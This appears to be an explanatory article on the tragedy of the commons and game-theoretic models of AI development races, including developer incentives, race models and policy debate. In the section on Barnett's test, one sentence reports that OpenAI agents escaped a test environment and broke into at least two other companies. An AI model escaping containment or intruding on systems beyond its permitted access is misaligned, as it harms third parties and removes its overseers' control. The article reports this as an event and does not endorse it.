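# The Tragedy of the Commons in AI Development, and When Cooperation Has Outcompeted Defection

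## What is the tragedy of the commons?

The tragedy of the commons is the argument that people who share a resource will ruin it, because each keeps the whole gain from using more while the damage falls on everyone. *The Tragedy of the Commons*, a 1968 essay in *Science* by the biologist Garrett Hardin, gave the argument its name and its standard example, a pasture that fills with cattle until it fails. Others have since applied it to fisheries, forests, radio frequencies and the air. It also comes up in arguments about the race between companies and states to build advanced artificial intelligence, where each may gain by moving fast while everyone shares the danger.

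### The herdsman's sum

Hardin starts with a pasture open to all. This may do no harm for centuries, while war, poaching and disease keep the numbers of men and animals below what the land can carry. Once peace and health remove those limits, each herdsman asks what he would gain from one more animal. He gets all the proceeds when he sells it, a gain of nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the loss from overgrazing, so he bears only a fraction of −1. He adds the animal, and then another. Every other herdsman reasons the same way, and so "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

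Taken literally, those numbers would not lead to ruin. An animal that brings in about 1 and does 1 of damage leaves the herdsmen, as a group, roughly where they were. The damage has to be larger than the gain to ruin them.

Suppose ten herders share a pasture and each can add one cow. A cow is worth 1 to its owner and does 3 of damage, which falls equally on all ten. The owner bears 0.3 of that damage, so adding a cow leaves them 0.7 better off whatever the others do. For example, if the other nine have each added a cow, the tenth ends at −2.7 by not adding one and at −2 by adding one. So all ten add a cow, and each ends at 1 − (10 × 0.3) = −2. If none of them had added a cow, each would have stayed at 0.

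Now cut the number of herders to two. Each bears 1.5 of the damage from a cow worth 1, loses 0.5 by adding it, and leaves it at the market. Nobody has become kinder or better informed. (With three herders the private share of the damage is exactly 1 and a herder has no reason to choose either way. The tragedy starts at four.)

In general, write *b* for the private gain, *D* for the total damage and *n* for the number of users who share it equally. The tragedy occurs when

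*D*/*n* < *b* < *D*.

The left-hand inequality means the owner gains from adding the cow, and the right-hand one means the group as a whole loses. If *b* is larger than *D*, the group gains overall from the extra cow. If *b* is smaller than *D*/*n*, the owner would lose by adding it, so a self-interested owner won't.

The formula leaves out two things that matter in practice. The first is that users are seldom equal. A herder who owns most of the cattle bears most of the damage, so he may hold back for his own sake. The second is that *D* depends on how heavily the pasture is already used, and one more cow on an empty pasture does no harm. Hardin illustrated this with the American bison. In the early nineteenth century, a plainsman could kill one, cut out the tongue for dinner and leave the rest without wasting anything that mattered. The same act would appal people once only a few thousand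 bison remained.

### Lloyd's pasture and the arms race

William Forster Lloyd, professor of political economy at Oxford, used the example of the pasture before Hardin, in a lecture on population that he published in 1833. In a later encyclopedia entry for Econlib, Hardin quoted Lloyd's starting question, "Why are the cattle on a common so puny and stunted?" Lloyd answered by comparing the common with an enclosed field. A man who overstocks his own field gains nothing, because the extra animals take fodder from the ones he already has, but if he puts them on a common, they take most of their fodder from other people's animals.

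In *Cold War Pastures*, the historian Fabien Locher (2013) argues that Lloyd's peasant does not see the harm he is doing, because each new animal makes the others only imperceptibly thinner, whereas Hardin's herdsman sees it and carries on because he knows the others will too. Locher traces the herdsman's harder character to game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, which grew rapidly during the Second World War through work on hunting submarines and bombers. If so, information might save Lloyd's common but would not help Hardin's. Locher probably overstates the difference, though. Lloyd also wrote that "considerations of interest" stop a prudent man from overstocking his own field, and stop him at a different point on a common, which is very close to the herdsman's calculation.

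Hardin's essay opens with nuclear weapons and turns to cattle later. He cites a 1964 article in which Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York observed that both sides in the arms race were steadily gaining military power and losing security. They judged that this dilemma had "no technical solution." Hardin defines a technical solution as one that needs new techniques from the natural sciences but little or no change in people's values or morals. His own example of a problem without one is how to win at noughts and crosses against an opponent who understands the game.

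Hardin did not describe the arms race as a commons, and he expressly set aside whether Wiesner and York were right. He used their category for his real subject, overpopulation. He thought more food would only bring more people, so his remedy was political, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon." Some of that coercion was mild (taxes, parking meters), but he also wanted to end the freedom to have children, and Locher documents his lifelong support for eugenics, including compulsory sterilisation. The herdsman's arithmetic does not depend on these views.

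### Goods, side effects and owners

Economists classify goods by excludability, or whether it is practical to keep people from using them, and rivalry, or whether one person's use leaves less for others. In 1954, Paul Samuelson divided goods into two types: private goods, which are both excludable and rivalrous, and public goods, which are neither. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom recounts how she and Vincent Ostrom later treated both properties as matters of degree and added common-pool resources, which Samuelson's scheme lacked.

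| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves others about as much |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to keep people out** | Common-pool resource: fishery, groundwater, forest | Public good: national defence, knowledge, weather forecasts |
| **Easy to keep people out** | Private good: food, clothing, cars | Toll or club good: theatre, private club |

The danger with a common-pool resource is overuse, while the danger with a public good is that nobody contributes to it. The herders' gains and losses are reversed here, because a contributor bears the whole loss and shares the gain with everyone. Suppose each of ten people can give up 1 unit to produce 3 units of benefit, shared equally among all ten. A contributor gets back 0.3 from their own contribution and is 0.7 worse off, so nobody contributes, even though each person would be 2 better off if everyone did.

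An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. The term describes actions, unlike the categories in the table above, which describe things. When a cow does 3 of damage shared among ten herders, the 2.7 that falls on the other nine is an externality. Pollution is a familiar example. Hardin called it the commons in reverse because the polluter puts something into the commons instead of taking something out. A factory owner discharges his waste because treating it would cost him more than his share of the harm. Since air cannot be fenced like a pasture, Hardin looked to laws and taxes for pollution and to something like private property for grazing land.

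The rules about who may use a resource are separate from its physical characteristics. Hardin's pasture is a case of open access because anyone may use it. A pasture is group property if a village owns it, keeps out outsiders' cattle and limits its own, even if the grass is the same and just as hard to fence. The summer pastures of the Swiss Alps and the common forests of Japan are both group property. *Common Property as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy* (Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop, 1975) was an early objection to confusing open access with group property, and Hardin later conceded that he should have written about the "unmanaged" commons. McKean, writing for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, points out that people confuse goods with rights, and rights with owners, and so end up awarding unlimited rights to a resource that can run out. Finding out how real commons have fared,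 with or without owners, takes historical research and fieldwork, because the herdsman's calculation can't settle it.

### Three games

Some failures to cooperate have a different structure from the herders'. Cooperating means accepting a private loss, or forgoing a private gain, for a benefit that others share. Defecting means taking the private gain and leaving everyone to share the resulting loss. Three simple games cover most of the ways these choices can interact. In each table below, the first number in a cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own.

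The two herders face a **prisoner's dilemma** if the value of a cow rises from 1 to 2. Each herder still bears 1.5 of the damage from every cow, so adding one now leaves its owner better off.

| | B holds back | B adds a cow |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −1.5, 0.5 |
| **A adds a cow** | 0.5, −1.5 | −1, −1 |

A and B are each better off by 0.5 with the cow, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is therefore the bottom right cell, though both prefer the top left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* dates the game to 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Playing repeatedly against the same person changes the incentives considerably. Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences to make the game easier for an audience of psychologists to follow. The textbook chapter *Some Classic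 Simultaneous-Move Games* identifies this game as the root of problems with fisheries, rangelands and the climate.

The collapse of the Newfoundland cod fishery looks like a tragedy of the commons among fishermen, but it was partly the result of officials' miscounting. *A Tragedy with No End* (Distillations, 2024), a magazine history of Hardin's essay, reports that landings rose from 360,000 tons in 1959 to 810,000 in 1968, and that the mass of living cod fell by 93% between 1962 and 1992. The Canadian government then closed the fishery, which put some 30,000 people out of work. An international commission had set catch quotas in 1970, but it based them on too high an estimate of the stock.

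In a **stag hunt**, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | B hunts the stag | B hunts hares |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts the stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A hunts hares** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

This game has two equilibria, one where both hunters go for the stag and one where both go for hares. Neither hunter gains by cheating a partner who turns up. A fears that B will not turn up, and with these numbers A should hunt the stag only if A thinks the chance that B will come is above two thirds. Group work that fails unless everyone contributes has this form, as the textbook chapter *Practical Reasoning in Potentially Cooperative Decisions* illustrates. A believable promise solves a stag hunt, but the same promise is useless in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because each player would rather break it.

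**Chicken** takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The textbook *Social Dilemmas* gives a gentler version, in which a school asks parents to bring refreshments for a party. A busy parent's first choice is for someone else to bring them, the second is to share the work, the third is to do it all, and the last is for the children to have no party.

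| | B helps | B leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **A leaves it** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The equilibria are the two cells in which exactly one parent does the work, and the parents disagree about which one it should be. A standoff between nuclear powers is a game of chicken if each wants the other to back down but would rather back down itself than go to war. A pasture can also be a game of chicken if it would survive one extra cow but collapse under two.

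It is hard to tell from behaviour alone which game people are playing, so one has to know how they rank the outcomes. Two hunters who come home with hares may have wanted the stag, and two herders on a ruined pasture may each have preferred ruin to being the only one to hold back.

### Groups inside groups

So far each player has been a single person who decides alone, but many real players are groups. A multi-level system has units inside larger units, such as cells in bodies or firms in countries, with competition at more than one level.

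Whether a tragedy occurs can depend on whether individuals or groups make the decisions. Suppose the original ten herders, whose cows are worth 1 each, are split into two villages of five, and each village council decides for its members. An added cow does 3 in total damage, half of it to its own village. The council counts that 1.5 against the cow's value of 1 and forbids it. The land and cattle are the same as before, but the councils now face the same choice as the herders in the two-herder case. If cows are worth 2, however, each council gains by letting its members add them. Both councils do so, and the dilemma returns, this time between villages.

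An act can also be cooperation at one level and defection at another, so calling it cooperative means little without naming the group that benefits. In a cartel, firms agree to sell less to keep the price high. Each firm could earn more by secretly selling extra, so a firm that keeps to the agreement is cooperating with the others, giving up a private gain for a shared benefit. But customers pay the higher price, so in the wider economy the same restraint is defection. Similarly, an army depends on soldiers who take risks for one another, and a state may use that army to seize a neighbour's land.

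Hardin believed that relying on conscience to restrain people would eventually eliminate conscience. If a government appeals to people to have fewer children, those who listen will leave fewer descendants than those who don't, and the habit of listening will die out. He thought this would happen whether parents passed on the habit through genes or teaching, and he extended the argument to any appeal for restraint in using a commons. The argument depends on children taking after their parents and on nothing else rewarding the conscientious, and neither is certain.

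To **outcompete** a rival, whether the competitors are genes, firms or customs, is to persist, grow or be copied more than the rival does. These don't always happen together, since a village may shrink while its neighbours adopt its grazing rules. A competitor can outcompete its rivals and still end up worse off than before. If nine of the ten herders add a cow worth 1 and one holds back, the nine end at −1.7 each and the tenth at −2.7, so the defectors have outcompeted the cooperator even though all ten have lost. Cooperators do better when whole pastures are compared, because ten herders who all hold back stay at 0 each, while ten who all add a cow fall to −2 each. The extra cow therefore spreads if herders imitate whoever is best off on their own pasture, but restraint spreads if whole communities imitate the most prosperous community they can see.

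## What is the shared resource when AI developers compete?

Most of Hardin's pasture has an obvious counterpart in AI. The herders are the frontier developers (companies whose models are among the most capable yet built) and the states that want their own companies to win. Adding a cow means training or releasing a more capable model before anyone has finished checking that it is safe. The developer keeps the revenue, the investment and the lead over its rivals, but nearly everyone suffers if the model helps cause a disaster.

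The shared resource in AI development is harder to identify than the grass in Hardin's pasture. One candidate is a shared margin of safety. The world can presumably absorb some careless releases, because people notice the faults and repair them. If it can absorb only so many at once, each risky release leaves less room for the next, and the margin is a common-pool resource. But perhaps each release adds its own small chance of disaster, whatever other developers do. In that case developers aren't using up a shared margin, and the risk is a shared harm, like the pollution that Hardin called the commons in reverse.

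Time for safety research is more like the shared pasture. Researchers need time between the first signs of a dangerous capability and its release. Any developer can shorten that time for everyone by moving sooner, and no developer can reserve a share of it. A head start, however, belongs to the leader, who can use it for safety work. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, relies on this point in a comment on Sharpe (2025), *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, an essay against building AI that matches the most capable humans at nearly everything. He argues that a tighter race between countries leaves less "slack" for making such systems safe, so he opposes a pause by the United States alone, which would shrink its lead.

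Public trust is the resource most like a shared pasture, since one company's accident can turn customers and voters against the whole industry, and trust can grow back. But trust is partly private, because a company can build its own reputation. According to Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, credits his company's emphasis on safety with reassuring corporate buyers. Fortune also suggests that his constant talk of danger may be part of the problem.

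| | Hard to keep developers out? | Does one developer's use leave less for the rest? | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Margin of safety** | Yes | Only if the world's capacity to absorb mistakes is limited | Common-pool resource if so, otherwise a shared harm |
| **Time before dangerous systems arrive** | Yes | Yes | Common-pool resource |
| **Published safety research** | Yes | No | Public good |
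| **Public trust** | Partly | Yes | Common-pool resource, with a private part |

The table includes published research because people often confuse it with the time needed to do the research. The danger with published research is free-riding, which Clemson News' *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* illustrates with people who use a subway without paying their share.

The remedy depends on what kind of resource is shared. Users can divide a limited resource into quotas, but if every AI release adds some risk, there is no safe quantity to divide, and developers have to judge how much risk each release is worth.

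### The developer's sum

Suppose a developer gains 10 billion dollars by moving early and adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. The catastrophe would cost the developer 500 billion, roughly everything its owners have, and the world 100 trillion. (These numbers are invented.) The developer's expected loss is 1% of 500 billion, or 5 billion, so moving early leaves it 5 billion better off. The world's expected loss is 1 trillion, or 990 billion after subtracting the developer's 10 billion gain.

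The developer bears one two-hundredth of the damage, like a herder on a pasture with 200 equal users. It would hold back only if the added risk exceeded 2 percentage points, but the world would be better off if it held back whenever the added risk exceeded 0.01 percentage points.

If five developers each move early and each add a point of risk, each gains 10 billion and bears an expected loss of 25 billion, leaving all five 15 billion worse off than if they had all waited. But each does 5 billion better by moving early, whatever the others do, so the developers face the same dilemma as the herders. With only two developers, each would break even and the whole net loss would fall on outsiders.

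Now suppose that if one developer waits, a rival will move early and create the same one-point risk. The developer then faces the expected loss of $5 billion either way, so moving early is worth the full $10 billion to it. Its choice also doesn't change the risk to the world. This reasoning is correct for one developer, but the rival can reason the same way. If both waited, the world would avoid an expected loss of a trillion dollars, and neither can achieve that alone. Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago describes the developers' reasoning in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*: since a catastrophe would also hit firms that stayed out, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

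A larger risk, such as 10 percentage points, turns the game into a stag hunt. A developer with no rivals would wait, because it would expect to lose 50 billion for a gain of 10 billion. If it is sure that a rival will move, it moves too, because it faces that loss anyway. But each of the two would hold back if it trusted the other to do so. The results of formal models of the race depend largely on which of these games developers are playing.

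### Where the comparison strains

The small number of frontier developers protects the public less than a small number of herders protects a pasture. The pasture became safer when the ten herders became two because the herders owned all the cattle and suffered all the damage, but most of the people an AI catastrophe would hurt own no part of an AI company. Suppose the five developers formed a council to decide for all of them. Together they would lose 2.5 trillion in the catastrophe, so they would forbid an early move that added a full percentage point of risk, since it would raise their expected loss by 25 billion for a gain of 10 billion. They would allow one that added 0.2 points, which would raise their expected loss by 5 billion and everyone's combined expected loss by 200 billion. An agreement among developers could therefore remove much of the danger and still leave far more than the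 public would choose.

Experts see a similar mismatch. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, sharing the experts' reasons with one another between rounds. The experts judged AI users and the public the most exposed, and general-purpose developers and governments the most responsible for acting. They estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive racing would cause catastrophic harm within five years if practices stayed the same. That figure can't be used directly in the developer's calculation, because a financial loss of 100 billion dollars was enough to count as catastrophic, and the example assumes a loss a thousand times larger.

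A catastrophe might also destroy the AI developer that caused it, which gives the developer a reason for care that a factory owner with a tall chimney lacks. But this incentive has a limit, because a company that would lose everything in a 10 trillion dollar disaster would lose no more in a 100 trillion dollar one. Counting the lives of its staff changes little. If a thousand employees each valued their own life at 10 million dollars, the company's expected loss from the one-point risk would rise from 5 billion to 5.1 billion dollars.

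Overgrazed pasture usually thins over several seasons, and herders can see it happening, but AI could do its damage all at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes recoverable disasters from three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future. It examines these as possibilities and gives no forecast. The loss of influence could be as gradual as overgrazing, with people handing over one decision after another until they have no realistic way to take them back. Users of a shared resource can learn its limits by exceeding them only if the resource recovers, and human influence would not recover from such a loss.

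The prize may also go to a single winner, whereas every herder on a shared pasture can profit. A developer that expects to win might prefer racing to any agreement, in which case the race would not be a tragedy for that developer.

### Five conditions

The most systematic attempt to fit AI to Hardin's argument is that of Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper that first appeared in December 2025 and has since gone through substantial correction. Dasdan looks for five conditions:

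1. Several actors decide independently, and none can solve the problem alone.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays each actor more, whatever the others do.
4. Every actor would be better off if all showed restraint than if none did.
5. Enforcement is difficult, because no authority stands above the actors, nobody can check what they do at a reasonable cost, or nobody can believe their promises.

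He proves that if the third and fourth conditions both hold, universal defection is the only equilibrium and leaves everyone worse off than universal restraint would. When the actors are identical, both conditions are also necessary for this result. The proof doesn't rely on enforcement being difficult, but that difficulty supports his separate hypothesis that the bad outcome will last.

The five developers who each add a point of risk meet both payoff conditions, but the two rivals facing a 10-point risk don't, because each would wait if the other did. Dasdan argues that real developers do better by racing whatever their rivals do, because racing gains them a lead if rivals wait and keeps them from falling behind if rivals race.

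Dasdan answers the problem of the single winner by arguing that a catastrophe would hit the winner too, that nobody knows in advance who will win, and that rivals may copy, steal or rediscover whatever the winner has. His argument depends mostly on the catastrophe. It has to be likely and severe enough to outweigh the prize, and developers have to take it into account when they decide. He concedes both points and calls the second "more tenuous."

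He also argues that AI is harder to coordinate than chemical, biological and nuclear weapons were. Inspectors can look for nuclear materials and plants, but AI developers can copy software instantly and hide some of their work. Poison gas carries a stigma, while leading in AI brings prestige. Armies had conventional substitutes for gas, but he sees no close substitute for AI. Governments also had decades to learn from weapons already used. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, and the convention banning chemical weapons came 78 years after their first large-scale use in 1915. Some facts make AI easier to coordinate, since frontier training is very expensive and needs chips and data centres that outsiders can partly observe.

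AI does worse on most of his eight points of comparison, but counting them overstates the case. The points on strategic value, overlapping military and economic motives, and the difficulty of separating civilian from military uses all rest largely on the fact that AI is useful to both armies and businesses. His "Tragedy Index" also overstates the difference. It gives AI 3,981 and gives climate change, nuclear rivalry and bank runs 1,000 each, but he grades each condition himself on a scale where every step multiplies the score by ten, so the fourfold gap reflects an average difference of 0.6 of a grade. A larger collective loss also raises the index, even though it can give the actors more reason to cooperate.

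Dasdan acknowledges most of these limitations. He calls the index a heuristic and the arms-control comparison a qualitative judgement. He says his case for the two payoff conditions in AI is an informal argument, not a derivation, and he leaves open whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. He also says that a verifiable voluntary pause of at least twelve months by the major developers, for example, would count against his view.

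### Power in the wrong hands

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman had already used "tragedy" in a different sense in *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, an essay Just Security published in 2023. Hardin's herders are equals who could, in principle, agree to restrain one another. Chesterman argues that interest in regulating AI is lowest among the people best placed to do it and highest among those with the least power to bring it about.

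He gives three causes. First, power has moved from public bodies to companies. Universities released most machine-learning models in 2014, but by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant ones. Second, most states fear that strict rules will drive innovation elsewhere. Third, international bodies already struggle with problems like the climate, and they offer little role to the companies that now dominate AI. He proposed an international agency modelled on the one for atomic energy, but admitted that governments created that agency while the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still fresh in memory.

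The herdsman's calculation leaves out that even if everyone agreed the race was a mistake, somebody would still need both the power and the motive to stop it. Part of this has changed since 2023. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how an Anthropic model that found long-hidden flaws in widely used software pushed the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper.

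### Do private and public interests really diverge?

The researcher Matthew Barnett thinks AI developers barely push the harm from their work onto others. In a comment on Sharpe's essay in May 2025, he argued that extinction would kill developers along with everyone else, so they can't dump the harm on outsiders as a factory dumps waste into a river. The main benefits, higher incomes and earlier medical advances, would also be widely shared. He drew on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which society weighs faster growth against a greater chance of extinction. On this view, companies that seem to be forced into a race are instead acting on different estimates of the benefits and risks.

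This argument has a gap, because the developer in the example suffers in the catastrophe but still counts only one two-hundredth of the damage. A company that thinks its rivals are at least as dangerous counts even less, because it considers only the risk it adds to theirs. Total risk can then rise in small steps, each of which seems minor to the company taking it.

Barnett has a good point about the benefits, though. The example also leaves out how an early move may help people who pay the developer nothing. If those benefits came to more than 990 billion dollars, the world would gain from the early move despite the risk. They could be that large. If AI were going to add 4 trillion dollars a year to the world's income, having it three months sooner would be worth 1 trillion. Moving early would then clearly be worth it if the added risk were 0.1 percentage points, an expected loss to the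 world of 100 billion, but waiting would be better if it were 5 points, an expected loss of 5 trillion. Barnett later granted that competition speeds AI up, and narrowed his claim to say that the best pace for society is not much slower than the actual one. The argument then depends on the size of the risk, which nobody has measured well.

Disagreement about that risk is itself an obstacle. A commenter on the forum post *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* observes that people in an ordinary commons agree that their situation is bad, so they can agree to penalise whoever makes it worse. People do not agree on which threats to human survival are real.

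Barnett also proposed a test. If developers wanted everyone to slow down but felt unable to do it alone, they would lobby for international limits while racing in the meantime, and he knew of no such lobbying. By July 2026 there was some. Axios reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international means of slowing development. The petitioners said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure." OpenAI helped shape the petition's wording, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June.

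That counts against Barnett, though the petitioners may also have other motives. Chesterman suspects that large companies ask for rules partly to raise their competitors' costs. Beliefs had also changed, as Barnett's account would predict. Altman spoke of pacing after OpenAI's own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. But this change does not explain why the petitioners thought they needed everyone else to slow down too.

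### Will customers pay for safety?

If buyers prefer safe AI, a careful developer may not have to choose between caution and profit. Anthropic president Daniela Amodei made this case in December 2025, as reported in WIRED's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" she said, according to Briefly's digest of the article. Her brother Dario told Fortune that "businesses value trust and reliability."

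They are probably right about the harms that fall on customers. A bank loses money if a model leaks its clients' data or invents figures, so it will pay more for one that doesn't. But most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people other than the customer. A customer who would lose 1 billion dollars in a catastrophe would value removing a 1% risk of it at 10 million dollars, and would get the same protection if only other customers paid. This makes protection from catastrophe a public good, unlike reliability, which a developer can sell to one buyer at a time.

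The two overlap, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more dependably may serve both. Customers will therefore pay for some of the research that the public needs, but they have little reason to pay for a delay that mainly benefits strangers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) warned that competitive pressure could lead companies to invest too little in safety. Dario Amodei had a similar worry while he was at OpenAI, according to TIME's 2024 profile *Inside Anthropic*. Fortune reported in February 2026 that he admitted to a tension between safety and commercial pressure even as head of Anthropic, whose customers were supposed to want safety.

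## Why might developers race when all of them fear the outcome?

Extra testing delays a release, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer that delays may lose customers to less cautious rivals. Hurrying may be good business if the worst outcome is a faulty product, but it makes less sense if the worst outcome is a disaster that would ruin the winner along with everyone else. Economists and AI researchers have built models to work out how much safety a developer would give up even then. In the simplest of them, each developer chooses its level of safety only once.

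### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that most later researchers build on or dispute. Several teams compete to build the first AI, which they expect to be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The outcome then depends only on the winner's *s*. The AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

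A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, but a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can let it win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. Or it can undercut the leader. To win, it has to make up the gap in capability by choosing a safety just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ. Undercutting pays only if

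*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The follower therefore won't undercut the leader as long as the leader's safety is no more than its lead divided by the enmity, Δ/*e*. If the leader were safer than that, the follower would undercut it, the leader would respond, and the two would push each other back down. The leader has no reason to go lower, because it is already winning. It ends up at Δ/*e*, or at full safety if Δ/*e* is above 1, which is the rule Armstrong and colleagues give.

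With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. The follower has no precautions left to drop. At half enmity, the same lead gives a safety of 0.6 and a 40% chance of disaster. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing. It would have just under a 30% chance of its own success instead of a 60% chance of its rival's, which it values half as much.

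A tie is the worst case. If neither team has a lead, both cut safety to zero, even if there is only slight enmity between them. Disaster is then certain and both teams get nothing. Both would have done far better at full safety, but from there each could have guaranteed a win by being slightly less careful than the other.

### More teams, more knowledge

The full model sets each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the more capability matters relative to cutting corners. At μ = 1, a team that drops every precaution can just make up for the largest possible gap in capability. With two teams, the average gap is then a third, which makes the overall chance of disaster 67% at full enmity. With five teams, the average gap between the top two falls to a sixth, and the chance of disaster rises to 83%.

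Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **μ = 1, full enmity** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **μ = 1, half enmity** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **μ = 2, full enmity** | 0% | 33% | 42% |

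In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' ability, because they can't tell when cutting corners would make the difference. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, and so do two teams that know they are evenly matched. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own ability or their rivals' as well depends on the enmity between them and on how much ability matters.

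Adding teams can even reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. At half enmity and μ = 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team seldom beats four others. In most other cases, adding teams increases the danger, so the three authors suggest encouraging teams to merge. They also suggest building trust between teams, but acknowledge that keeping capabilities secret could make that harder.

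### When is it dangerous to know a rival's strength?

In this model, a team that is even slightly ahead is certain to win, which makes a close race extremely dangerous. Real research involves more luck. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) adds luck to the two-team model through a number, *m*, that sets how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 0, each team has a 50% chance of winning. At *m* = 6, a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

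More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since a team gains more by cutting corners. Luck also changes how information affects safety. Teams that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and race harder. When luck plays a large part, the relaxing effect matters more. In one simulation, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, letting both teams know both capabilities was more dangerous than letting each know only its own when *m* was above about 6, and safer when it was below. Letting neither team know any capabilities was still at least as safe as either. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later published this work in a journal as *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024).

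The 2022 draft also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's system is dangerous too, each team can rely partly on the other's precautions and takes fewer of its own. When two teams at full enmity know nothing about their capabilities and the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's, each chooses half the safety it would if only the winner's counted, unless it would have stayed at full safety anyway. Losers are also more likely to be the weak teams that cut corners.

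Unlike the teams in the 2013 model, states may be able to wait until they understand a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose knowledge grows over time. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. If the trailing state is far behind or only moderately hostile, it doesn't gamble, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. If it is very hostile and not far behind, it cuts corners because it has no other way to win, and catching up makes the race safer. The 2013 model instead treats a narrow gap as the most dangerous case regardless of hostility. The disagreement matters for policy because holding back a hostile rival that is close behind could make that rival more reckless.

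A little evidence comes from people playing such a game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. That chance could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Neither raising the maximum from 60% to 90% nor participants' general appetite for risk made a significant difference to how often they chose unsafe development. They were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so.

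Being ahead also made players more careful if both had just played safe, but this effect was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. The researchers looked for these patterns after their preregistered hypotheses failed. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment tests how people respond to competition, not how they respond to the threat of a shared disaster.

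### Does it matter how many firms there are?

The 2013 model takes the number of teams as given and leaves out money. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) put both into a model of firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI brings "doom" (the paper's term for an existential catastrophe) but delays AGI's arrival.

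If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then comes sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Above a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that gets there, yet all of them still race.

Each firm is like the developer that moves early because it is sure a rival will. It faces the danger either way, and racing at least gives it a chance at the prize. Chief executives who warn about AI while spending billions on it may therefore be sincere. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita points out in UChicago Harris's account of the work (2026) that they may also want regulation for selfish reasons, because rules that bind every firm relieve each one of the pressure to keep up.

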